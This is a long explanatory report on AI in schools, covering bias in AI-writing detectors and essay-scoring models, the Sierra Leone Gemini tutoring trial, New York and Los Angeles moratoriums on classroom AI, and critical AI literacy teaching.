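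### Detectors and the 2023 finding

AI detectors became known for bias because of a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays (19.8%). Students like Ostovitz, who check their homework with several detectors, therefore can't assume that one detector will correct another's mistake.

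Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The model gives each word a probability based on the ones before it. For a text of N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(word | earlier words))

If a language model gave every word in a text a one-in-ten chance, the text's perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to produce predictable text, so low perplexity can be a sign of AI. But someone writing in a second language may also produce predictable text, because she knows fewer words. Using a newer language model, Al Ali and colleagues got average values equivalent to a perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones.

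Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, the detectors flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified their words. They flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made the word choices sound more native, so a student could avoid a false accusation of using AI by having ChatGPT revise the essay.

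This was strong evidence about those seven detectors, but the comparison between the groups was rough. The writers differed in age, country and essay topic as well as first language, and each group had fewer than 100 essays.

### What later tests of detectors found

Later research has mostly found a smaller gap in English. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) tested 16 detectors on student essays and compared results by gender, race, income and English-learner status. Their employer, the security company Pindrop, says most detectors flagged English learners' essays more often, but the effect was usually small and no detector was fair or unfair on every comparison.

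AI detectors may also be less accurate on some dialects. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open-source detectors on human writing and reported recall, which they treat as a sign of how well a detector recognises human work. Three of the four had clearly lower recall on African American English than on Standard American English (0.52 against 0.72 for one detector). The texts were short social media posts from separate collections, so these results are weak evidence about school essays.

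Al Ali and colleagues tested three types of AI detector on Czech writing and found that none was systematically biased against learners of the language. Learners' essays were less predictable than those by native schoolchildren, with perplexities of roughly 32 and 24. Learners' limited vocabulary makes their writing more predictable, but their mistakes make it less so, and Czech word endings give them many chances to make mistakes. For a simple detector the researchers built, the kind of text mattered much more than the writer's first language. It wrongly flagged about 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared with 8.7% of learners' essays.

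A student's risk of being wrongly flagged can depend even more on which detector her school picks. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on pre-ChatGPT manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service. Six detectors wrongly flagged between 88% and 100% of the originals, while four flagged fewer than 1%. After human editors corrected the manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. A student who pays for an editor might therefore lower her risk at one university and raise it at another. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so it can't measure a gap between groups.

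Commercial detectors seem to have improved the most. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It labelled virtually no essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written, and the researchers found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If the error rates are similar, most of that gap comes from differences in AI use. However, GPTZero provided free access for the study, and applicants to a selective master's programme probably write better English than many school pupils.

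GPTZero says its latest version wrongly flags none of the 91 TOEFL essays. These essays have been well known since 2023, so developers have had time to make sure their products pass. Even a perfect result on 91 essays is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3%, or 30 of every 1,000 honest essays. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, another large seller of detectors, reported a significantly higher false positive rate for non-native writers only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Non-native writers could therefore still face the higher rate if a teacher pastes in a single paragraph.

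The 61% figure therefore no longer describes the best commercial detectors, but a free detector that a teacher finds online may still be that bad. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an audit by Jabarian and Imas in which open detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI. When the auditors capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only one of the four detectors they tested, a commercial one, could still detect AI text.

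Researchers disagree about whether better design can remove the remaining bias. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that detectors trained on examples, like older ones, rely largely on how typical a text is. On this view, people who write in a typical way will always be at greater risk of being wrongly flagged, and removing that signal would also remove much of the detector's ability to find AI text. But Al Ali and colleagues report that current detectors can work well without relying on perplexity. Both claims could be true, because a detector could ignore perplexity and still use another sign of typical writing.

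### Permitted help and unspoken suspicion

Some unfairness comes from how schools use detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 64% to 80% of academic abstracts after light editing by AI, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. AI did change these texts, so the flags aren't exactly errors. But if a school allows students to correct their grammar with AI and then treats a flag as proof of cheating, the students who need the most help with grammar will be accused most often. English learners who translate their own drafts with AI face the same risk. More than 96% of AI-written texts got past both detectors after the researchers disguised them, so a student who cheats and hides it may be less likely to be accused than one who only used AI to correct grammar.

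Without a detector, teachers have to judge for themselves whether a student used AI, and their suspicions can also be wrong or affect grades. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to rate essays and say how likely each one was to be AI-written. The staff did better than chance, but GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays they suspected. The staff also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers accounted for the essays' measured quality and whether GPTZero had labelled them as AI-written. A student may hear that a detector flagged her essay and be able to appeal, but a reader who suspects her can lower her mark without telling her why.

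### Leaving the student's identity out

A school's simplest precaution is to keep names, race and language status out of the prompt. This should help most with feedback. Tan and colleagues found that stating a characteristic in the prompt often had about ten times the effect that students' real characteristics had when the prompt didn't mention them. A company could remove those fields before sending an essay to the model, without retraining it.

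It would do much less for scoring or detection. Neither Jadhav and colleagues nor Gayed described the writer to the models they tested, and a detector normally receives only the text.

Part of the reason is that writing reveals things about its author. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to guess students' gender and first language from their essays alone. It guessed gender for only 8% of students, but 92% of those guesses were right. For nearly every student, it guessed whether they were a native speaker, and it was right 82% of the time. Answering "native" every time would have done better, because 90% of the students were native speakers. The best evidence that the model can tell the two groups apart comes from the one essay topic where a quarter of the writers were non-native. On that topic it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native".

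GPT-4o scored the essays in a separate session. Its scoring errors were larger for non-native writers than for native ones, but only when it had correctly identified their language background. The model may recognise non-native writers and mark them differently, or essays with many signs of a second language may be both easier to identify and harder to score. The study can't separate these explanations.

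A model can also treat groups differently without identifying anyone. Japanese has no equivalent of "a" and "the", so software that takes off points for missing articles will take more from Japanese speakers, even if the prompt leaves out who wrote the essay. A developer could delete a proxy such as a postcode from the dropout models, but this proxy is part of the essay that the software has to read. Losing these points is reasonable if the teacher is assessing English grammar, but not if the teacher is assessing history, because a student can understand the causes of a war and still leave out articles.

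Teachers can act on that distinction by telling the software what to comment on instead of who the student is. A teacher could ask for two comments on the argument and one on a recurring grammar mistake, and use the same request for the whole class. But Jadhav and colleagues found that the software may not follow such instructions when it gives marks, so someone still has to compare its results across groups. The school needs to record students' first languages to make that comparison, even if it never shares them with the model.

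## Unequal access, missing representation and the case for refusing the tools

An English learner who gets poor comments from an AI tool still has access to one. Other students have no such tool, or have one whose makers never considered students like them. Some educators conclude that schools should hurry to include these students, while a growing number of parents and teachers want schools to stop using the tools.

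Educational AI has three gaps: who can use it, whose speech and culture its training data cover, and who has a say in designing and buying it. Closing one doesn't necessarily close the others. A grant for laptops won't help a child whose accent the software doesn't recognize, and better accent recognition won't give a say to parents who learn about the software only after the school has bought it.

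### Devices, paid models and trained teachers

Shaun Harper, an education professor at the University of Southern California, has visited hundreds of American schools and colleges. In *AI will worsen racial disparities it didn’t create* (2026), Harper describes wealthy private schools where every student has a laptop, and underfunded public schools with mostly Black and Latino students and fewer, older computers. Harper gives no national figures, but demands that governments disclose which schools benefit from their spending on AI. New York City officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

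Students with a device may still get a weaker model if they can't pay. EngageAI's bill of rights for educators therefore calls for a smaller quality gap between free and paid tools. This gap also affects how far research results apply, since students in a trial may use a better model than their school could afford.

Malek Ash and Senseman found that most American public school teachers have had no guidance on using AI for grading. Microsoft (2026), which sells products to educators, reports that training is the support they ask for most often. American public schools employ more than three million teachers. The National Academy for AI Instruction, a partnership between the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and three AI companies, aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive.

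### How missing data becomes worse service

Suppose an AI reading tutor listens to children read aloud and moves them to a harder book when it counts fewer than 10 mistakes in 100 words. Its developers trained it mostly on recordings of one accent. It mishears 5 words in 100 from children with that accent and 15 in 100 from children with a less common one. If a child from each group misreads 3 words in 100, the tutor will count about 8 mistakes for the first child and 18 for the second, who has to stay on the easier book.

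The company might not notice. If only 5% of its users have the less common accent, the tutor mishears 5.5 words in 100 overall, and the company can truthfully advertise an accuracy above 94%. If the second child gets bored and stops using the tutor, the company will also have fewer recordings of that accent for training the next version.

Most of the AI detectors that Basu and colleagues tested were worse at recognising human writing when it was in African American English. A tutor that speaks only mainstream English may also lead African American students to perform below their ability, judging by Finkelstein and colleagues' experiment with an on-screen character.

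Software can also fail disabled students, and so can banning it. Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) recommends that policymakers stop focusing on restriction and treat AI as a way to widen opportunity. A standard published by Accessibility Standards Canada (2025) covers both risks, with provisions for equivalent alternatives to an AI system, feedback from people with disabilities and conditions under which an organisation should halt the system.

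### Who designs and buys the software

The National Education Association (NEA), America's largest teachers' union, says in its *Five Principles for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education* that the people who build AI are overwhelmingly young, White, male and without disabilities. The union argues that developers may not notice when a tool works badly for people unlike themselves, and it wants a wide range of educators to take part in design. Its evidence about who builds AI is a 2022 survey of programmers in general, so the makers of educational software may differ somewhat.

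Families often find out late that schools are using AI tools. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother, learned from her son, then in fourth grade, that his class was replacing physical books with AI-powered reading assessments. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Clancy joined other parents last year to demand a moratorium. New York City Public Schools reviews software before using it, but the review covers only privacy and security, according to the district's *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The district says it is committed to developing the ability to evaluate algorithmic bias, effects on equity and whether students learn from a tool.

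### Why exclusion can be a harm

Harper argues that people created racial inequality in schools long before AI. Black students received textbooks that richer, mostly White schools had thrown away, and in the pandemic many poorer students sat in cars outside libraries to use the Wi-Fi. If AI tools help students learn and prepare for work, students who get them last will fall further behind, even if every tool treats its users equally. An audit of the software would not find this harm, because the affected students aren't in the data.

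Refusing the tools in school may also leave richer children with access to them, because their families can pay for a good AI tutor at home. Children who rely on the school's computers would lose access.

AI may also give poor schools tutoring they could not otherwise afford. Human tutoring works well but costs too much for most students. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), researchers from Google and the maths platform Eedi tested a tutoring model on 165 students at five British secondary schools. Students tutored by the model later solved 66.2% of problems on new topics, while students who had only human tutors solved 60.7%. However, an expert tutor checked every message the model drafted, so a school with no money for tutors couldn't pay for this arrangement either.

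Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested a cheaper arrangement in Ghana. They gave students a phone for one hour a week, during study hall, to practise with an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp. Among about 500 students, those with the tutor gained 0.36 standard deviations more than those without it (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). The researchers equate this with roughly an extra year of learning. Some of the gain may have come from the extra hour of maths rather than the AI.

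### The trial in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce and fewer than two-thirds of students finish junior secondary school. The trial ran from October to December 2025 and involved 1,763 students aged 13 or older at 12 government-supported schools. Researchers randomised the 48 maths classes within each school and grade, assigning half to use Google's Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly lessons and half to have their usual lessons. The chatbot ran in Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers.

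In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic and put students in pairs at a tablet or computer. One student typed while the other took notes and helped think of questions, and then the class discussed what they had learned. Teachers wrote the opening prompts, and in a day of training they had learned to include the students' grade and country so that Gemini's replies would be at the right level. Including these details is one way a teacher can make up for missing representation.

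The Gemini classes did 0.258 standard deviations better on the final maths test after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Without the adjustment, the gain was 0.216 and not statistically significant, partly because the Gemini classes happened to start slightly behind.

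The researchers put the gain from about 15 hours of use at 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is so large mostly because students there usually learn little in a year. In the trial's ordinary classes, the average score hardly changed between the two tests. The access argument is strongest here because the lessons the AI partly replaced taught students so little.

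Google DeepMind led the project, with support from the Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and a separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. These precautions make it harder to skew the result, although Google's staff also led the writing of the report.

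The Gemini classes in the trial also got devices, worked in pairs and had a monitor at each school who charged the tablets and fixed problems. All the teachers, including those in the ordinary classes, had the same training, so training alone doesn't explain the gain. But the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini, or whether spending the same money on teachers or textbooks would have done more good.

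### Who gained most

Students who were already good at maths gained the most. These are the estimated effects of the Gemini lessons, worked out from the trial's published models:

| Students | Effect on final score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average at the start | +0.45 |
| Average at the start | +0.25 |
| One standard deviation below average at the start | +0.06 |
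| Grade 8 | +0.35 |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 |

The estimate for weaker students is too small to distinguish from zero. Seventh-graders with Gemini did slightly worse than other seventh-graders. That loss is statistically significant in the researchers' model, but it is based on only 16 classes, so it could easily be a fluke. Google DeepMind's own summary, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), acknowledges that stronger students benefited most but leaves out the grade 7 result.

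Girls gained about as much as boys. The researchers suspect that poor reading holds some students back, but English reading ability made no detectable difference to students' gains. Working in pairs may have hidden the problem, since a weak reader could rely on a partner.

*Teaching with Gemini* acknowledges that new educational technology often widens achievement gaps and that better models won't fix this by themselves. The tool may have narrowed the gap between the schools using it and richer ones elsewhere, but widened the gap between students in the same classroom.

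### The case for refusing

People who want schools to refuse AI argue that whoever brings an untested product into a classroom should have to show that it is safe and useful, because children can't repeat a year of school if it turns out badly. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, called classroom technology "a huge experiment on kids" in a May speech reported by Sparks (2026).

Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asks New York City to stop signing contracts for AI products and to pause its use of software that students interact with or that mines their data. Its signers include parents' groups, teachers and a few academics, among them Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University. They argue that students learn through their relationships with teachers and by thinking for themselves, and that AI weakens both. They also say that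 schools banned phones ten years too late.

The petition also answers the access argument, saying that the money spent on educational software could pay for smaller classes, repairs or childcare. If a rich school hires more teachers while a poor one gets a chatbot, the poor school's students have access to AI but are still worse off. Madaio and colleagues' argument that a fair model can serve an unjust arrangement applies here.

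Some of the petition's evidence is weaker than its argument. It cites an MIT study in which students who wrote essays with AI showed less brain activity, and says there is increasing evidence that AI "rewires your brain". But less activity while a chatbot does part of the work doesn't show a lasting change in the brain. The petition has better evidence for its claim that bias in AI models affects the feedback students get, as Tan and colleagues' experiment with identical essays showed.

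Other trials suggest that how students use AI strongly affects how much they learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Nottingham in which 572 students learned some Esperanto. Those with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions and did no better on a test taken without it, even if they had received brief advice on using it to learn. In another trial the paper reviews, guided use raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use had almost no effect. A critic can reasonably say that many students will use AI without guidance, because few teachers have had any themselves.

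### The moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles

New York and Los Angeles had both banned ChatGPT by January 2023 and relaxed their position within months. In March 2026, New York's schools department proposed guidelines that left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. The proposal prompted a backlash (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Parents took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall (Bamberger, *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*). In June, 29 of the 51 city council members asked for an immediate pause, ArcaMax reported. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

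On 2 September, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that students use directly, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the city's total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Up to 50,000 high school students can use one of five approved tools, such as a reading program limited to 15 minutes a week. Los Angeles announced a broader one-year ban the same day, covering generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

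New York's policy also bars teachers from using AI for grading, monitoring behaviour, or deciding on placement, promotion or graduation, though they may use it to plan lessons. This rule affects fewer daily lessons than the moratorium, but it prohibits some of the uses where bias could harm students most.

The moratorium exempts assistive technology in a disabled student's education plan and other tools that English learners need. With these exemptions, the city concedes part of the access argument by accepting that taking a useful tool from these students would harm them.

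Campaigners were pleased, but Mills Rodrigo reports that their coalition objects to the high school pilots, the loose limits on staff and the lack of measures for judging the tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the coalition, wants the next policy to restrict AI further in high schools because of what is known about chatbots and teenagers' mental health.

### What Microsoft promised

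A week after the moratoriums, Microsoft and the AFT announced privacy and safety terms that American school districts can add to their contracts with the company. On 2 December, Microsoft followed this with a plain-language guide for parents on how its AI tools work in schools and what controls teachers have. Keierleber reports that Anthropic has since adopted the AFT's terms.

Under the terms, Microsoft can't sell student or teacher data or, apart from a narrow exception for safety, train AI models on it. It must report breaches within 72 hours, and it can't offer chatbots that act as students' companions. High-risk decisions need human review. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, adds that providers must disclose and fix gaps in accessibility and fairness and pay for an independent study. If the company breaks the terms, a district can end its contract and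 seek damages, according to the AFT.

Clancy called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that failed to address parents' worries about learning and well-being. This criticism is harsh on the privacy terms, which a district can enforce in court. But none of the ten protections on the fact sheet requires a company to show that students learn more with its product. Michael Mulgrew, who leads New York's teachers' union and helped announce the agreement, still supports the city's ban, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026).

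The privacy terms also have gaps. They allow companies to use "telemetry", usage data with identifying details removed, to improve their products, though not to train generative models. Sparks cites research in which AI models identified people from supposedly anonymous data by combining small clues, although none of the studies used school records.

The full text, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), limits the protections further. They apply only to districts that ask for them, and the agreement lapses after two years unless both sides renew it. By early December, about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest. The terms cover generative AI designed mainly for education, so they exclude a general office assistant that a school also uses. They also exclude a dropout model like Wisconsin's, because it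 generates predictions and not text. Companies must test regularly for fairness across groups of students, which could help with missing representation if they publish enough for outsiders to check.

### Whether students with the least would learn more

Supporters and critics of access tend to compare different students. The Sierra Leone trial is good evidence that AI can help in schools where ordinary lessons achieve little, as long as teachers plan its use and somebody provides the equipment. It's also evidence that the weakest students in those schools may gain almost nothing.

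The trial is a poor guide to New York's decision. The city has more qualified teachers than Port Loko District, so its students have more to lose when a chatbot takes over part of a lesson. The trial also left out children under 13, who make up most of the students under the moratorium. A better test would compare AI tutoring with human help that costs the same, with separate results for students who started furthest behind.

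### Whether schools can see the harm first

Tests can reveal some harms before any child uses the software. Tan and colleagues found biased feedback by running old essays through the models, and a district could ask companies for similar tests before it signs a contract. A company could also test a reading tutor on recordings of children with different accents. For this kind of bias, a school can make a purchase depend on the results without refusing every tool.

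Other harms take time to appear. A nine-week trial that ends with a maths test can't show whether students grow dependent on a chatbot over several years or talk less to their teachers. The critics are right that a school can't rule out such effects in advance, but a moratorium won't reveal them unless someone studies students who do use AI.

New York's pilots are a chance to do that, though the city plans only a "limited" evaluation. Any high school can apply, and the schools that do will probably have more enthusiastic teachers or better equipment than the rest. If students in the pilots do well, nobody will know whether the software was the reason. The city could fix much of this by choosing among applicants by lottery. The pilots run in general education classes, so they may also reveal little about many disabled students.

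### Who decides

Harper and the campaigners differ on access, but both want parents involved in decisions about school technology. Harper wants Black parents at school board meetings and city council hearings, with a say in which technologies schools use and who profits from them. The New York coalition wants parents, teachers and students to shape the next policy. EngageAI's bill of rights includes educators' freedom to resist AI tools as well as adopt them.

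They disagree about what should happen until everyone has had that say. Harper fears that Black students will wait while others move ahead, and the campaigners fear that schools will build their lessons around the software before anyone asks parents. Research can't settle which delay is worse, because that depends on how people weigh a missed benefit against a harm they didn't choose. It also matters who speaks for the poorest families. The signatures and the council letter show that opposition in New York is organised and has political support, but not whether these families share it.

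New York has promised an advisory coalition of students, parents, teachers, officials and experts, which will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. Districts' power is also limited because they depend on companies for basic software. Google, the largest supplier of educational technology to American schools, said a district could turn off its AI features only by giving up Google search as well, according to Keierleber. In early December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

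## What critical AI literacy adds to ordinary AI literacy

New York plans to include students in the coalition that will advise it on AI. To be useful there, a student needs to know how to ask why the city bought a program, whose essays its makers trained it on and which of her classmates it serves badly, not just how to write a good prompt. Ordinary AI literacy lessons may touch on these questions, but they are the main subject of critical AI literacy.

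### Where the terms come from

Researchers typically use a definition of AI literacy that Duri Long and Brian Magerko published in 2020. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, quote it as a set of competencies that allow people to "critically evaluate AI technologies", communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. This definition already includes criticism, and critical AI literacy widened what students are supposed to criticise.

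Much of that widening comes from Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who taught poor adults to read in the early 1960s, when Brazilians who couldn't read weren't allowed to vote. In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, Freire attacked what he called the banking model of education, in which a teacher deposits facts in passive students. He wanted people to discuss the conditions of their lives as they learned to read, and then to change them. Veldhuis and colleagues draw on Freire in their description of critical AI literacy, in which learners "analyze, question, critique, and transform the information they encounter" (quoted in Noh, Fields and colleagues, 2026, *You Can Actually Do Something*).

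*Critical Artificial Intelligence literacy* (Veldhuis et al., 2025) sets out four dimensions of critical AI literacy, which Ojeda-Ramirez, Durall Gazulla and Peppler summarise in *Emergent Technology, Emergent Critique* (2026). Students disrupt the commonplace by questioning what most people take for granted about AI. They consider multiple viewpoints, including those of marginalised communities. They focus on the sociopolitical, or how AI is connected to power and inequality, and they take action.

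In a lesson on AI detectors, for example, a class might ask why people assume software can identify who wrote an essay, then read an account by an English learner whom a detector wrongly flagged. They could discuss why the school, rather than the student, decides what counts as proof, and then write to the head teacher to propose a different policy. Long and Magerko's definition of AI literacy doesn't require students to try to change how their school uses AI.

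### One set of essays, two lessons

Suppose a class is studying software that marks history essays out of 10. The teacher brings in ten essays she has already marked, five of them by students who write in a regional dialect. The software's marks are all within one point of hers. Both she and the software give the dialect essays an average of 6 and the others an average of 7.

In a competence lesson, students check whether the software's marks are right by comparing them with the teacher's. They find that the marks agree closely and conclude that the software is good enough for a provisional grade.

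In a critical lesson, students ask whose work the developers counted as right when they built the software. They reread the essays and may find that the arguments are equally good in both groups, which would mean that the teacher and the software both take off a mark for dialect. The students would then want to know who wrote and marked the essays in the training data, and whether anyone told the markers to ignore dialect. They might also ask their teacher about her own marking, which could be uncomfortable.

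The students might equally find that the dialect essays had weaker arguments, and a good critical lesson has to allow for that. Students also need the skills from the competence lesson, since they won't notice a pattern of wrong marks if they can't recognise one. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the class may only be able to guess at the answers unless it tests the software by changing an essay's dialect but not its argument.

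### What official frameworks ask for

UNESCO published an AI competency framework for students in 2024. The OECD and the European Commission released a draft AI literacy framework for schools in May 2025 and planned to finish it in 2026. The Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026) outlined England's plans on 29 November.

| | On bias | On action |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Students learn about the ethical problems of AI, and later how to design systems with ethics in mind | Students consider whether to use AI for a problem at all, and what AI means for them as citizens |
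| OECD and European Commission (2025 draft) | Students explain how AI can amplify biases in society | Students decide whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces |
| England | Pupils progress from "recognising misleading content in primary to understanding bias in secondary" | Pupils learn "how to discuss issues respectfully" in citizenship lessons |

The three frameworks treat bias fairly similarly but differ on what students can do about it. UNESCO's framework goes furthest, because it lets students conclude that a problem doesn't need AI. In the OECD and Commission draft, the user makes the decision alone. A student can reject a chatbot's summary of a novel, but she can't get out of a remedial course by rejecting an algorithm's prediction.

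England's new digital content is mainly about information that reaches pupils, including misinformation and the way algorithms shape what they see. Karim wants pupils to learn about decisions that software makes about them. A pupil could become good at spotting slanted news stories and still not know how to question a grade like those Ofqual's algorithm produced in 2020.

The plans could still change. According to the department's consultation page, *Education for all* (2026), people can comment until 7 February 2027. The government intends to publish the final curriculum that summer, and schools will start teaching it in September 2028.

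### What the teaching is for

Supporters of AI literacy disagree about its purpose, and each purpose leads to a different lesson about the reading tutor that mishears some children's accents. If the purpose is competent use, students learn to notice the errors and tell their teacher. If it is informed citizenship, they also discuss what evidence a school should ask for before buying such a tutor. If it is resistance to injustice, they ask why the developers had so few recordings of those accents, and they work with the affected families to have the tutor improved or removed.

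The British government often talks about skills and work. In its *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls for "more emphasis on practical skills from money to AI", and new vocational GCSEs may cover data and AI. Many American schools also teach a form of competence. The Star's *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026) reports that for many schools, AI literacy means helping children see chatbots' flaws.

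The Fulcrum's *We’re teaching kids to use AI for jobs* (2026) argues that AI literacy is a civic skill as well as a career skill. The Kapor Foundation, an American organisation that works on racial equity in technology, goes further in *Responsible AI and Tech Justice for K12 Education* (2026), which calls for students to examine how technology comes to be made and what harm it does, and to "harness the power of computing for justice".

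In the classroom these aims can be hard to tell apart. The citizens described in The Fulcrum question AI outputs and verify claims, as students would in a good competence lesson. The Kapor Foundation wants students to learn computing rather than avoid it. Gu and Ericson reviewed 124 studies of AI literacy published up to July 2024 and found that 88 had a practical aim such as preparing students for jobs, often alongside a critical one. They also found courses whose aims didn't match their content. The LearningML platform, for example, teaches only machine-learning algorithms, though its makers said their motivation was to educate critically thinking citizens.

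Competent use is a limited aim because the students a system judges are often not its users. An adviser, for example, may use a model to flag students at risk of dropping out. A flagged student may never see the model, so lessons in using AI well won't help her much. She needs to know that the model exists, what it can get wrong and whom to ask about it.

### Whether it is political

Critics can object that a lesson in resisting injustice assumes an injustice exists. Researchers still disagree about when educational software is unjust, and the New York placement algorithm was fairer to Black and Hispanic students than the old test. A teacher who taught only the cases where software did harm would give students one side of an open question. In England, this might also break the law that forbids schools to promote partisan political views.

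People who follow Freire reply that no lesson is neutral. A school that teaches students to write better prompts but never asks whether it should have bought the chatbot has also taken a position. That seems right, but having to choose which questions to raise doesn't entitle teachers to choose the answers. A class could study the New York algorithm and the Wisconsin dropout warnings, and a student who decides that the New York algorithm should stay may have thought as critically as one who wants to scrap it.

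It is less clear what teachers should do when a community doesn't want the subject raised. Noh and colleagues say critical AI literacy should take account of a school community's culture and political priorities. This makes sense for Becca, a teacher in their study whose students, mostly Latinx and Black, had strong feelings about police profiling. But if parents at a school think talk of racial bias is exaggerated, fitting the lessons to their priorities could mean leaving out the students the software treats worst.

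### Cynicism and lost technical knowledge

Students who hear about one biased system after another may decide that all AI is biased and that nobody can do anything about it. Noh and colleagues' interviews suggest this risk is real. At the start of their study, all five teachers felt powerless about AI, including the two who knew the most. One of those two, James, had heard of few cases in which anyone had fixed an algorithm.

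One remedy is to teach those cases. English students' protests helped get their grades changed within days, and seven New York colleges tried a fairer way to place students. Another is to give students something to do, such as testing a system. After a year of learning and teaching how to do this, James felt "less helpless". But Noh and colleagues acknowledge that testing a system doesn't provide a direct way to fix it. A student who finds bias in a company's chatbot may write to the company and never get an answer. If her teacher has promised that she can make a difference, she could end up more cynical.

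Another worry is that critical lessons will crowd out technical ones. Gu and Ericson found ten studies of school lessons devoted to AI ethics, and these lessons usually relied on open-ended discussion and spent little time on how AI works. That can leave students poorly prepared. For example, they won't learn much from discussing the Wisconsin warnings if none of them knows that the share of flags that are wrong is different from the share of graduates who are wrongly flagged.

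But the two kinds of teaching can happen in the same lesson. In 34 of the 124 studies, students learned how AI works and then used that knowledge to understand its effects on society. In one exercise, students have to program a fair and accountable system for selecting job applicants. The system uses a decision tree, a chain of simple questions that leads to a yes or a no, so students need to learn both how the tree works and how it could discriminate. Teachers in England seem to want this combination. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *What students and teachers in England want from a computing curriculum* reports that teachers asked for lessons on bias and training data but also wanted to keep programming, algorithms and networks.

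The bigger threat to technical understanding may come from lessons in using chatbots. The combined curricula made up half of the studies from 2021 but only 15% of those from the first seven months of 2024. Studies that treated AI as a tool increased rapidly over the same period, and few of them took a critical approach to the tools. These are counts of research papers, so they may not match what schools teach. The gap is probably wider at universities, since all ten of the ethics studies were in schools. In *Beyond technical skills*, McPhee and Jerowsky (2025) argue that universities also need to move past a purely technical understanding of AI.

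### What five teachers needed

Many teachers don't feel ready to give lessons like these. Noh and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than half of American computer science teachers feel equipped to teach AI, and a 2022 survey in which fewer than half covered the ethics or social effects of computing. They also cite research that found teachers are uncomfortable bringing ethics into AI lessons because they fear saying something wrong.

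Noh and colleagues followed five experienced computer science teachers at American public high schools for a year. In summer 2024 the teachers attended a week-long workshop where they tried out AI auditing (systematically testing a system from outside), heard from experts and met teenagers who had done audits. They also started designing four lessons, which they finished in online meetings that autumn and taught in their own classrooms over the winter and spring. They attended a second week of workshops in summer 2025. The project paid them for all the time they spent on it outside their teaching jobs.

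The researchers interviewed each teacher before the first workshop and again after the lessons. At first, the teachers mostly gave examples of bias from the news, such as predictive policing. Chloe, who said her knowledge had been "zero", talked about facial recognition in airports. A year later she talked about her car, her grocery store, concert ticket prices and the system her school used to track student data. The school's system is the most relevant example here because her students could ask the school about it. James had started to notice that an image search for professional skateboarders might show mostly male or light-skinned people.

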